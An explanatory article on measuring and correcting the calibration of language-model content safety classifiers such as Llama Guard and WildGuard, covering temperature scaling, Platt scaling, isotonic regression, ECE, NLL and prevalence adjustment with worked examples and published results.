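# Post-hoc recalibration of language-model content safety classifiers

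## What a guard model's score is and how its calibration is measured

A guard model is a language model that labels text in a chat system as safe or unsafe. It can label the user's prompt (prompt classification) or the chatbot's answer, with the prompt as context (response classification). If the label is unsafe, the system refuses the request or withholds the answer. Meta's Llama Guard series and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard are language models fine-tuned for this task. Other developers prompt a general-purpose model to judge safety instead.

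A guard model's verdict is based on a probability, which operators can use to block everything above 0.9, for example, and send the uncertain middle range to a human reviewer. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among inputs with an unsafe score of 0.9, about nine in ten should be harmful. Guard models tend to be poorly calibrated. Their scores cluster near 0 and 1, but their error rates are well above what such scores imply.

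Training a better calibrated guard model takes a lot of resources. Post-hoc recalibration takes fewer because it adjusts the model's scores without changing its weights. Only some methods need labelled examples. The methods that work on a single score are all simple operations on its log-odds.

### From label tokens to log-odds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. A guard model's verdict is itself a token, "safe" or "unsafe" in some guards and "yes" or "no" in others, so the raw material for a score is already there at the position where the verdict falls. Write u for the logit of the unsafe label and s for the logit of the safe one. The unsafe score is then

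p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

and the safe label gets the remainder, 1 − p. The model's confidence is the larger of the two, so it never falls below 0.5. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, computed scores this way for nine guard models, and Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, did the same with each guard's own pair of decision tokens.

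The calculation ignores every other token in the vocabulary, which usually makes little difference. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) prompted seven general-purpose vision-language models to answer U or S and measured the two letters' combined share of the full probability. It was above 0.99 for the Qwen3-VL models but averaged only 0.59 for Llama 3.2 on one of the two benchmarks, so the two-way score there leaves out much of what the model might have written instead.

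The log-odds, z, is the logarithm of the unsafe probability divided by the safe probability. Because both probabilities share a denominator, it reduces to a subtraction:

z = log( p / (1 − p) ) = u − s

A z of 0 means a score of 0.5, positive values lean unsafe, and negative values lean safe. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a z of about 4.6, and a score of 0.9999 to about 9.2. These scores differ by only about 0.01, but taken as probabilities, the higher one implies an error rate a hundred times lower. The log-odds scale makes that difference easier to see.

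Some guards don't get their log-odds from a verdict token. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words rather than writing left to right. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well the model restores them, once with the label "unsafe" in place and once with "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is used as z, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

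Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict are harder to recalibrate because the reasoning has nearly determined the label before the guard produces it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. No later adjustment can separate inputs that share the same score, so a method that adjusts label-token scores can do little for that guard.

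### Corrections as maps on the log-odds

Each single-score correction replaces z with a new value, which the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns back into a probability.

| Correction | New log-odds | Order of inputs by unsafe score | Label at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T, with T above 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Platt scaling | az + b | unchanged if a is positive | can change |
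| Contextual and batch calibration | z − c | unchanged | can change |
| Isotonic regression | any non-decreasing curve | unchanged except for new ties | can change |

Temperature scaling divides z by T. With T = 2, a z of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the score drops from 0.99 to 0.91. The label doesn't change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the sign of z. Subtracting a constant c can change the label. With c = 1, an input at z = 0.5 moves to −0.5 and flips from unsafe to safe. Platt scaling multiplies z by a and adds b, so temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and constant subtraction is the special case with a = 1. Isotonic regression replaces this linear function with a step function that never decreases.

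Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that label receives on an input with no content, such as a single space, and (in the version that matters here) rescales the two results to sum to one. This divides the odds by a fixed number and so subtracts a fixed number from the log-odds, which is why the method belongs in the table. Batch calibration gets its constant from a batch of unlabelled inputs. Liu and colleagues calculate it from the average probabilities over the batch, whereas Weng and colleagues subtract the average log-odds. The two constants will generally differ a little, but with either one, the log-odds of every input in the batch move by the same amount.

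None of these maps changes the ranking of inputs if it is strictly increasing. If two inputs have log-odds z₁ < z₂, a strictly increasing map g gives g(z₁) < g(z₂). Blocking everything above a threshold t on the old scale therefore catches the same inputs as blocking everything above g(t) on the new one. The correction makes the scores better calibrated, but any trade-off it allows between missed harm and false alarms was already available by changing the threshold on the raw score. It also leaves the AUROC unchanged, since that is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking because its flat steps map different scores to the same value.

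An operator who sends the least certain verdicts to human reviewers ranks inputs by their distance from z = 0 in either direction. Temperature scaling shrinks all those distances in proportion, so, as Hu points out, it leaves the review queue unchanged. A shift can change the queue. For example, subtracting c = 1 moves inputs at z = 3 and z = −2 to 2 and −3, so the less certain input becomes the more certain one. Averaging over several prompts or models combines several values of z, so it can reorder inputs in any way.

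All of these corrections need token probabilities, which some APIs hide. Hu had to leave the token-based calibration error of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini blank for this reason.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the inputs into bins by their stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of inputs in it:

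ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | observed_b − stated_b |

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N the total. Take a made-up guard that has labelled 100 inputs.

| Confidence | Inputs | Correct labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.11. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the guard's confidence implies a 2% error rate but the actual rate is 16%. In the lowest bin, the guard is slightly underconfident. The absolute value stops this underconfidence from offsetting the overconfidence in the other bins; without it, the total would be 0.09.

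The table's ECE compares the confidence of the chosen label with accuracy. Liu and colleagues measure it this way, using 15 equal bins between 0 and 1, of which a two-way decision can fill only the upper eight. Weng and colleagues also use 15 bins, but they group inputs by unsafe probability and compare that probability with the share of inputs that are harmful. The two methods can give very different results on the same data, so ECEs from the two papers are not directly comparable. Suppose 100 inputs have an unsafe score of 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 have a score of 0.1 and none are harmful. Measured on unsafe probability, both groups are off by 0.1 and the ECE is 10%. Measured on confidence, all 200 inputs fall in the same bin at 0.9 and the guard has labelled 180 of them correctly, so the ECE is zero. Overconfidence in the unsafe labels has cancelled underconfidence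 in the safe ones. If the bins are symmetric around 0.5 and none straddles it, the ECE measured on confidence cannot be larger than the one measured on unsafe probability.

The number of bins is less of a concern than the sample size. When Weng and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with 10, 15 and 20 bins, and with bins holding equal numbers of inputs, the average difference in ECE between the two scorers changed by at most 0.002. In a small dataset, each bin holds few inputs, so its accuracy varies by chance. The absolute value in ECE counts this variation as miscalibration in either direction, which biases the result upward. Hu, whose benchmarks have about 200 items each, pools them before computing ECE to reduce this bias.

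### Why a low ECE is not enough

A score can have almost no calibration error and still be useless for telling harmful inputs from safe ones. If a classifier gives every input the same unsafe score, equal to the prevalence (the share of inputs that are truly harmful), all inputs fall into one bin and the stated probability equals the observed frequency. The ECE is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Weng and colleagues tested a constant score on UnsafeBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe images. In its training half, 40.3% of the items are unsafe, and a constant score of 0.403 had an ECE of 0.022 on the test half and 0.026 on a separate benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. None of their seven models had an ECE as low with any of 15 individual prompts.

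Real models can show a milder form of the same thing. Among the five general-purpose models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others. A pooled ECE can also hide a large difference in calibration between harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most items, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items, 73% on benign ones, and 37% overall.

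Researchers therefore usually report the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, next to ECE. The NLL needs no bins. Each input's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, and the NLL is the average loss. A harmful input with an unsafe score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and 9.2 at 0.0001, which is about the total loss of 87 harmful inputs scored at 0.9. Confident errors dominate the average, which suits a setting where a guard might classify something dangerous as safe with near certainty. A constant score of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69 on any dataset, so it is a useful baseline. Many models do worse than this baseline. Weng and colleagues picked out the prompt with the median NLL for each of the seven models on each of the two benchmarks, and its NLL was higher than the constant's every time.

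NLL rewards good ranking as well as good calibration, but it too can favor a poor classifier. When Weng and colleagues chose the prompt with the lowest NLL on training data, two models ended up with a prompt that ranked inputs worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37. The prompt made more mistakes than a typical one, but its NLL was lower because it made them less confidently.

### How guard models score without any correction

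Liu and colleagues' audit, first posted in October 2024, is still the most thorough study of dedicated guards. They tested nine open guard models: three generations of Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, two classifiers from the HarmBench project, MD-Judge from the Shanghai AI Lab, and WildGuard. Six of the guards classify both prompts and responses, and the other three classify only responses. The twelve benchmarks include seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and one set of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Guards and benchmarks divide harm into different categories, so the comparison uses only the safe-or-unsafe verdict. The averages below were measured before any correction and exclude the attack set.

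| Guard model | Mean ECE on prompts (%) | Mean ECE on responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 |

In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor. Every guard exceeds that threshold, including the best on prompts (WildGuard, 14.4%) and the best on responses (MD-Judge, 11.4%). The guards are typically overconfident. On the prompts of WildGuardMix, a mixed set of ordinary and adversarial requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge showed this pattern less strongly.

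The prompt averages need some care because two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests (100 items) and the HarmBench prompts (239 items), contain only harmful items. On these sets, a guard that answers "unsafe" to everything with full confidence has an ECE of zero, and one that confidently misses a lot of harm has a high ECE, so the figure mostly reflects how readily the guard flags prompts. WildGuard's ECE is 4.4% and 6.3% on the two sets, while the original Llama Guard's is 32.6% and 68.1%. Each set also counts as much in the average as ToxicChat, which has 2,853 prompts. Over the five mixed sets alone, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1% and Llama Guard's falls to 19.7%, which narrows the gap between them from 14 points to less than two. Aegis-Guard-Permissive has the lowest average on those five sets, at 15.5%.

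Newer guards appear better calibrated, at least in published results. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published averages over seven benchmarks for thirteen guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. No row in the table below includes any correction for these benchmarks. They too measure ECE on the confidence of the chosen label.

| Guard model | Mean ECE (%) | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.33 |
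| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6 | 0.52 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.63 |

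Llama Guard 4 has a middling ECE, but its NLL is more than three times that of most of the other models and far worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every input 0.5. A modest number of wrong verdicts at extreme confidence would produce this combination, because each one counts for at most 1 in the ECE average but can add any amount to NLL.

The order near the top is fragile, because Llama Guard 3 trails LLaDA-Guard by less than a point and only because of one benchmark, BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 26.6% on BeaverTails, but averages 6.7% on the other six sets, compared with LLaDA-Guard's 7.9%. One of the seven sets, PHTest, is again one-sided, this time with only harmless prompts, many of which look harmful, and Granite Guardian 2B's ECE there is 65%.

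Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in both tables with the same published weights, yet both look much better calibrated in the later one. The difference between the tables should therefore not be read as progress from one year to the next. The choice of benchmarks explains only part of it, because WildGuard's results also differ on the same benchmarks. Its ECE on the OpenAI Moderation set is 33.8% in the earlier audit and 20.6% in the later one, and on ToxicChat it is 19.8% and 8.0%. Differences in prompt templates, data handling or binning probably explain the rest, though neither paper tests this. The safe comparison is between a guard's scores before and after a correction in the same study.

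## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a guard model's scores with a single number, the temperature T. The operator collects inputs with known labels, records the guard's two logits for each one, and finds the T that gives the lowest NLL on those examples. From then on, the operator divides both logits by T before computing the unsafe score:

p = e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(s/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

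A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident guard, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A chatbot's temperature setting uses the same formula, but it applies to every token in the vocabulary and is set by hand to make the text more or less random.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed temperature scaling for image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They tested it on 19 combinations of model and dataset, and it lowered ECE in all but one, where ECE was already below 1%. In one image classifier with 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with about ten thousand parameters overfitted and raised the same classifier's ECE to 25.5%. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still lower the loss by making every prediction more confident. The resulting overconfidence is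 largely a matter of scale, so a single parameter can correct much of it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether probability forecasts were calibrated.

Dividing the log-odds by T takes the T-th root of the odds. An unsafe score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At T = 2.7, the odds become 5.5 to 1 and the score drops to 0.85. At T = 9, the odds become 1.7 to 1 and the score drops to 0.62.

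| Raw unsafe score | Score at T = 2.7 | Score at T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Temperature scaling moves no score across 0.5, so the labels and accuracy at that threshold stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction guarantees this. With two labels, replacing the logit z with az + b never changes a verdict only if b is zero and a is positive. At other thresholds, temperature scaling can change verdicts. An operator who blocks everything above 0.9 and then applies T = 2.7 without moving the threshold will block only inputs with a raw score above 0.997.

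### Fitting the temperature

Finding T is easy. As a function of 1/T, the NLL is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and Mattei and Loureiro show that there is exactly one best value if the fitting set contains at least one wrong verdict. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for two labels, the condition

Σ |z_i| × (confidence_i − correct_i) = 0

where confidence_i is the confidence after rescaling and correct_i is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In words, average confidence must equal accuracy once each input has a weight equal to the size of its raw log-odds.

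Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.99, and 85 of them are right. All the verdicts have equal weight in the fit, so the rescaled confidence has to be 0.85. The raw log-odds z are 4.6 and the rescaled log-odds must be 1.73, so T is about 2.65. With real scores the weights differ, and a verdict at z = 10 counts ten times as much as one at z = 1. A few wrong labels in the fitting set can therefore raise T for every input if the guard was extremely confident on those items.

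Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it doesn't need much data. In the example, an accuracy measured on 100 verdicts has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. One standard error either way gives a T between about 2.2 and 3.1, and the corrected confidence would be off by about as much as the measured accuracy.

Temperature scaling can fail badly when a small fitting set contains no errors. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and scaling makes the guard completely certain of every prediction. A guard with a 5% error rate has roughly a one in thirteen chance of classifying 50 random examples all correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding values of T below 1, so that scaling can never add confidence, or slightly smoothing the labels.

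### General-purpose models used as guards

The largest gains on safety data were measured on Safety-Flag, a benchmark that Hu built from seven existing datasets. They cover question-and-answer pairs about many kinds of harm (BeaverTails), unsafe prompts mixed with harmless ones that look dangerous (XSTest), everyday moral judgments (Ethics), adversarial prompts (WildGuard), general unsafe interactions (Aegis), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and veiled hostility towards social groups (ToxiGen). Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and converted the original labels to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, two stronger models relabelled 150 items without seeing the converted labels. Their agreement with those labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

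Six general-purpose models then judged every item by choosing option A to flag it or option B to let it pass. Hu reports that their average confidence was 94%, but they were right only 74% of the time. For each model, Hu fitted one temperature T on a random half of the pooled items and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | Reduction |
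|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 3.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 | 4.1× |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 6.0× |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 2.8× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 3.2× |

Five of the six models have little room left to improve their ECE. Each test half has only about 700 items, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of two or three points by chance. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest temperature and by far the highest remaining error.

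Hu also tested a simpler option that needs no labelled data, which was to ask the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings had an ECE between 4.0% and 18.9%. The temperature-scaled token probabilities were better calibrated than the ratings for every model except OLMo-2-7B.

These results are close to a best case because the fitting and test halves of each split come from the same pool, with the same seven sources and the same share of harmful items. The figures after scaling also describe the pool as a whole, which can hide large errors on single datasets. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 44.6% on BeaverTails and 3.9% on Aegis, and no single T can be right for both. All six models are general-purpose models following a prompt, which is the most important limitation for operators of guard models. Hu also tested four dedicated guards but fitted no temperatures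 for them. The guards were less overconfident before any scaling, with an average ECE of 13% on benchmarks that don't overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

### Dedicated guards

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on dedicated guards. They fitted T for three generations of Llama Guard on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set, then measured ECE on the test set. For comparison, they also fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts from a different source.

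| Guard model and task | ECE uncorrected (%) | T from XSTest (%) | T from WildGuardMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

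The in-domain temperature reduced the error every time, but only by 18% to 30%, while Hu's temperatures reduced it by about two thirds or more. On prompts, the error of all three guards stayed well above 10%, the threshold Liu and colleagues use for poor calibration. The XSTest temperature barely changed Llama Guard 3's error on prompts and increased the error of two of the three guards on responses, an early sign that a fitted T may not carry over to other data.

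Na got a larger relative gain with ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter guard that judges a chatbot's answer together with the request and any image. A single temperature lowered its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Unlike the Llama Guard models, ResponseGuard doesn't use label tokens for scoring. A small trained component compares the model's internal representation of the conversation with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and the design keeps the log-odds between −10 and 10. The guard was therefore fairly well calibrated before any correction. Na doesn't state which examples were used to fit T, so it's unclear how closely they matched the test data.

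In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied how often a guard changes its verdict when a response is paraphrased. They grouped responses by the guard's original score and measured the share in each group with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label. After temperature scaling, that share fell from 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma among responses with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. Pinneri and Louizos read this as evidence that calibration makes guards more consistent.

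The method's arithmetic suggests another explanation. Temperature scaling changes no label at a threshold of 0.5, so every paraphrase that flipped the verdict before still flips it afterwards, and the total number of flips stays the same. But a T above 1 moves many confidently scored responses into the middle range. These responses rarely flip, so they lower that group's flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos also fine-tuned the guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which can reduce flips. This lowered ECE by up to 40%, which they compare to the gain from temperature scaling, and combining the two methods gave the best results.

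### Why the Llama Guard models gained so little

One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues capped T at 5, while five of Hu's six fitted temperatures were above that. If the best T for a Llama Guard model is 8, for example, a search that stops at 5 leaves the guard overconfident. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't report the temperatures they found. The cap could explain the whole shortfall only if the raw scores were very extreme. The original Llama Guard labels about 72% of the WildGuardMix prompts correctly. For its confidence to still be 20 points too high after its log-odds are divided by 5, the raw log-odds would typically have to be around 12, which is a confidence of 0.999995.

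The small fitting set is a weaker explanation. With 100 examples, the measured accuracy is typically off by four or five points, much less than the 16% to 20% ECE that remained on prompts.

A bias towards the safe label probably matters more. Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 61% of the 754 harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set but flagged only 2.4% of the 971 safe ones. Its "safe" verdicts were therefore right about 67% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts about 93%. For Llama Guard 3, the figures are 78% and 92%. If these models were well calibrated, they would be much more confident in their "unsafe" verdicts than in their "safe" ones.

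The published numbers suggest that the Llama Guard models were not overconfident in every bin. Their overall error rates on these prompts work out at 28%, 21% and 18%, and each model's uncorrected ECE is higher than its error rate. Because confidence never exceeds 100%, a guard that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE no higher than its error rate. Unless the ECEs and error rates come from different verdicts, some verdicts must therefore have been underconfident, most likely the "unsafe" ones. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which makes calibration worse for those verdicts while improving it for the rest.

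### What one temperature cannot correct

Because temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same temperature T, it can't lower a guard's confidence in one label and raise it in the other. If the more confident verdicts are less accurate, they remain more confident at any T. Correcting a bias toward one label requires adding a constant to the log-odds, as Platt scaling does.

Temperature scaling also can't lower the confidence in a chosen label below 0.5, even when that label is more likely wrong than right. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, and Hu's figures on human review imply that about 60% of the less confident half of its verdicts were wrong. Their average confidence should therefore be about 0.4, but temperature scaling can only lower it to 0.5, which helps explain why the model's ECE was still 11.8% after scaling.

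A higher temperature would have lowered that ECE. As T grows without limit, every score approaches 0.5, and since Llama-3.1-8B was right 54% of the time, its ECE would approach 4%. The scores would then contain no usable information. Minimising NLL avoids this as long as the differences between scores help predict the true label, which is a good reason to fit T on NLL rather than ECE.

When differences between scores barely help predict the label, fitting the temperature flattens the scores. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a study of models that make automated yes-or-no and similar decisions, several fitted temperatures on social-science tasks reached the top of the search range. This can happen because the range is too narrow for a model with extreme log-odds, or because the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether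 it is right. If extending the range and refitting brings the NLL clearly below 0.69, the value for a constant score of 0.5, the first cause is more likely.

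## Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds to temperature scaling the constant needed to correct a lean towards one label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T. The intercept b shifts every input's log-odds by the same amount, towards "unsafe" if b is positive and towards "safe" if it is negative. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one predictor, the guard's log-odds.

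An unsafe score of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, halving that gives 0.203 and subtracting 1 gives −0.797, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.31. The table compares this correction with temperature scaling at T = 2, which has the same slope but no intercept.

| Raw unsafe score | a = 0.5, b = 0 (T = 2) | a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
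| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With the intercept, a corrected score exceeds 0.5 only if z was above 2, which is a raw score of 0.88. At a cut-off of 0.5, the correction therefore changes the label of every input with a raw score between 0.5 and 0.88 from unsafe to safe. It also affects confidence in the two labels differently. Raw scores of 0.99 and 0.01 both mean 99% confidence, but after correction the "unsafe" verdict has 79% confidence and the "safe" verdict has 96%.

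The original Llama Guard needs a shift in the other direction, because on the WildGuardMix prompts its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only 67%. Suppose, for simplicity, that it gave every verdict with 99% confidence. A slope of 0.36 and an intercept of 0.94 would then make its confidence in each kind of verdict match that verdict's accuracy. A single temperature could only give all the verdicts the same confidence, 72%.

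### Fitting the slope and the intercept

The operator picks the a and b that give the lowest NLL on the fitting set. At that minimum, two sums are zero:

Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0 and Σ z_i (p_i − y_i) = 0

Here p_i is the corrected unsafe score and y_i is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a safe one. Temperature scaling also meets the second condition. The first condition, which temperature scaling does not impose, makes the average corrected score equal to the share of harmful inputs in the fitting set.

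The fit breaks down if every harmful example in the fitting set scores higher than every safe one, because the slope then grows without limit and the corrected scores go to 0 and 1. Platt's remedy, described in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), is to soften the labels. With N₊ harmful examples and N₋ safe ones, the targets become (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2) instead of 1 and 0. With 50 of each, the targets are about 0.98 and 0.02. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also warn against fitting on the classifier's own training data, where it makes unusually few mistakes.

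Some versions of Platt scaling use the raw probability as input instead of its log-odds. This works poorly for guard models because scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 are then nearly the same input. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives another reason to use log-odds: setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves an already calibrated score unchanged. No choice of a and b does this with raw probabilities.

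### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale is the right shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower chance of harm. Among all non-decreasing functions, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the fitting set, usually with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the fitting examples by raw score and give each one its label as a starting value, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe.
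2. Look for neighbours that are out of order, with a higher value followed by a lower one.
3. Pool them into a block and give the whole block its average value.
4. Repeat until the values never fall. A new input gets the value of the block that its raw score falls in.

Here is the procedure on eight made-up examples.

| Raw score | True label | Starting value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | safe | 0 | 0 |
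| 0.08 | safe | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | harmful | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | safe | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | safe | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.92 | harmful | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | safe | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | harmful | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth examples are out of order, so they pool to 0.5. That is still higher than the fifth example's 0, so all three pool to 0.33. The sixth and seventh pool to 0.5. Each final value is the share of harmful examples in its block.

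Eight distinct scores have become four, so an operator can no longer set a threshold that separates a raw score of 0.20 from one of 0.70. The bigger problem is at the ends of the range. A new harmful input with a raw score of 0.05 gets a corrected score of exactly 0, which makes its NLL infinite unless the software clips the value.

Isotonic regression needs far more data than Platt scaling because it estimates a separate frequency for each block of examples, and an estimate from a block of ten has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it overfits and does worse than Platt scaling when data are scarce. The documentation in Debian's copy of *calibration.py*, part of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 examples.

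With plenty of data, isotonic regression can outperform Platt scaling. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated neural networks that predict rain and loan repayment, holding out roughly 14,500 and 25,500 examples for validation. Isotonic regression lowered ECE to 0.8% for rain and 0.6% for loan repayment, while Platt scaling lowered it only to 3.8% and 2.5%. However, their Platt formula takes the raw probability as its input, which may account for part of the gap.

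*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that when a classifier gives only a few distinct scores, isotonic regression becomes a lookup table with one entry per score and leaves the possible decision boundaries unchanged.

### Prevalence and the intercept

Platt scaling makes the average score match the share of harmful inputs in the fitting set, so the fitted intercept depends on that share. Isotonic regression also depends on it, because each value it outputs is the observed share of harmful inputs in a group of fitting examples. Safety benchmarks are often about half harmful, whereas harmful requests may be a small fraction of a chatbot's real traffic. If so, a correction fitted on the benchmark will give scores that are much too high for that traffic.

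If prevalence is the only thing that differs, the remedy is one addition. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful are the prior odds, set by prevalence, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often harmful inputs look like this one than safe inputs do. On the log-odds scale the two parts add up. The operator can therefore take out the old prior and put in the new one:

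new z = z + log( π_new / (1 − π_new) ) − log( π_fit / (1 − π_fit) )

where π_fit is the prevalence in the fitting set and π_new the prevalence in traffic. Adding the same difference to b has the same effect.

Suppose the fitting set had equal numbers of harmful and safe inputs, but only 1% of traffic is harmful. On the balanced set, a corrected score of 0.90 means the odds that an input is harmful are 9:1. In traffic, the prior odds are 1:99 instead of 1:1, so the odds for that input become 9:99, or 1:11, and its score becomes 0.08. Only inputs that scored above 0.99 on the balanced scale are more likely harmful than safe in traffic.

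Small errors in the fit matter more after such a shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which derives the same formula for medical tests, notes that an error in the log-odds stays the same size, but its effect on the probability can grow or shrink. If the fitted log-odds were 0.5 too high in the example, the balanced score would be 0.94 instead of 0.90, a 4% overestimate. After the shift, it would be 0.13 instead of 0.08, an overestimate of more than 50%.

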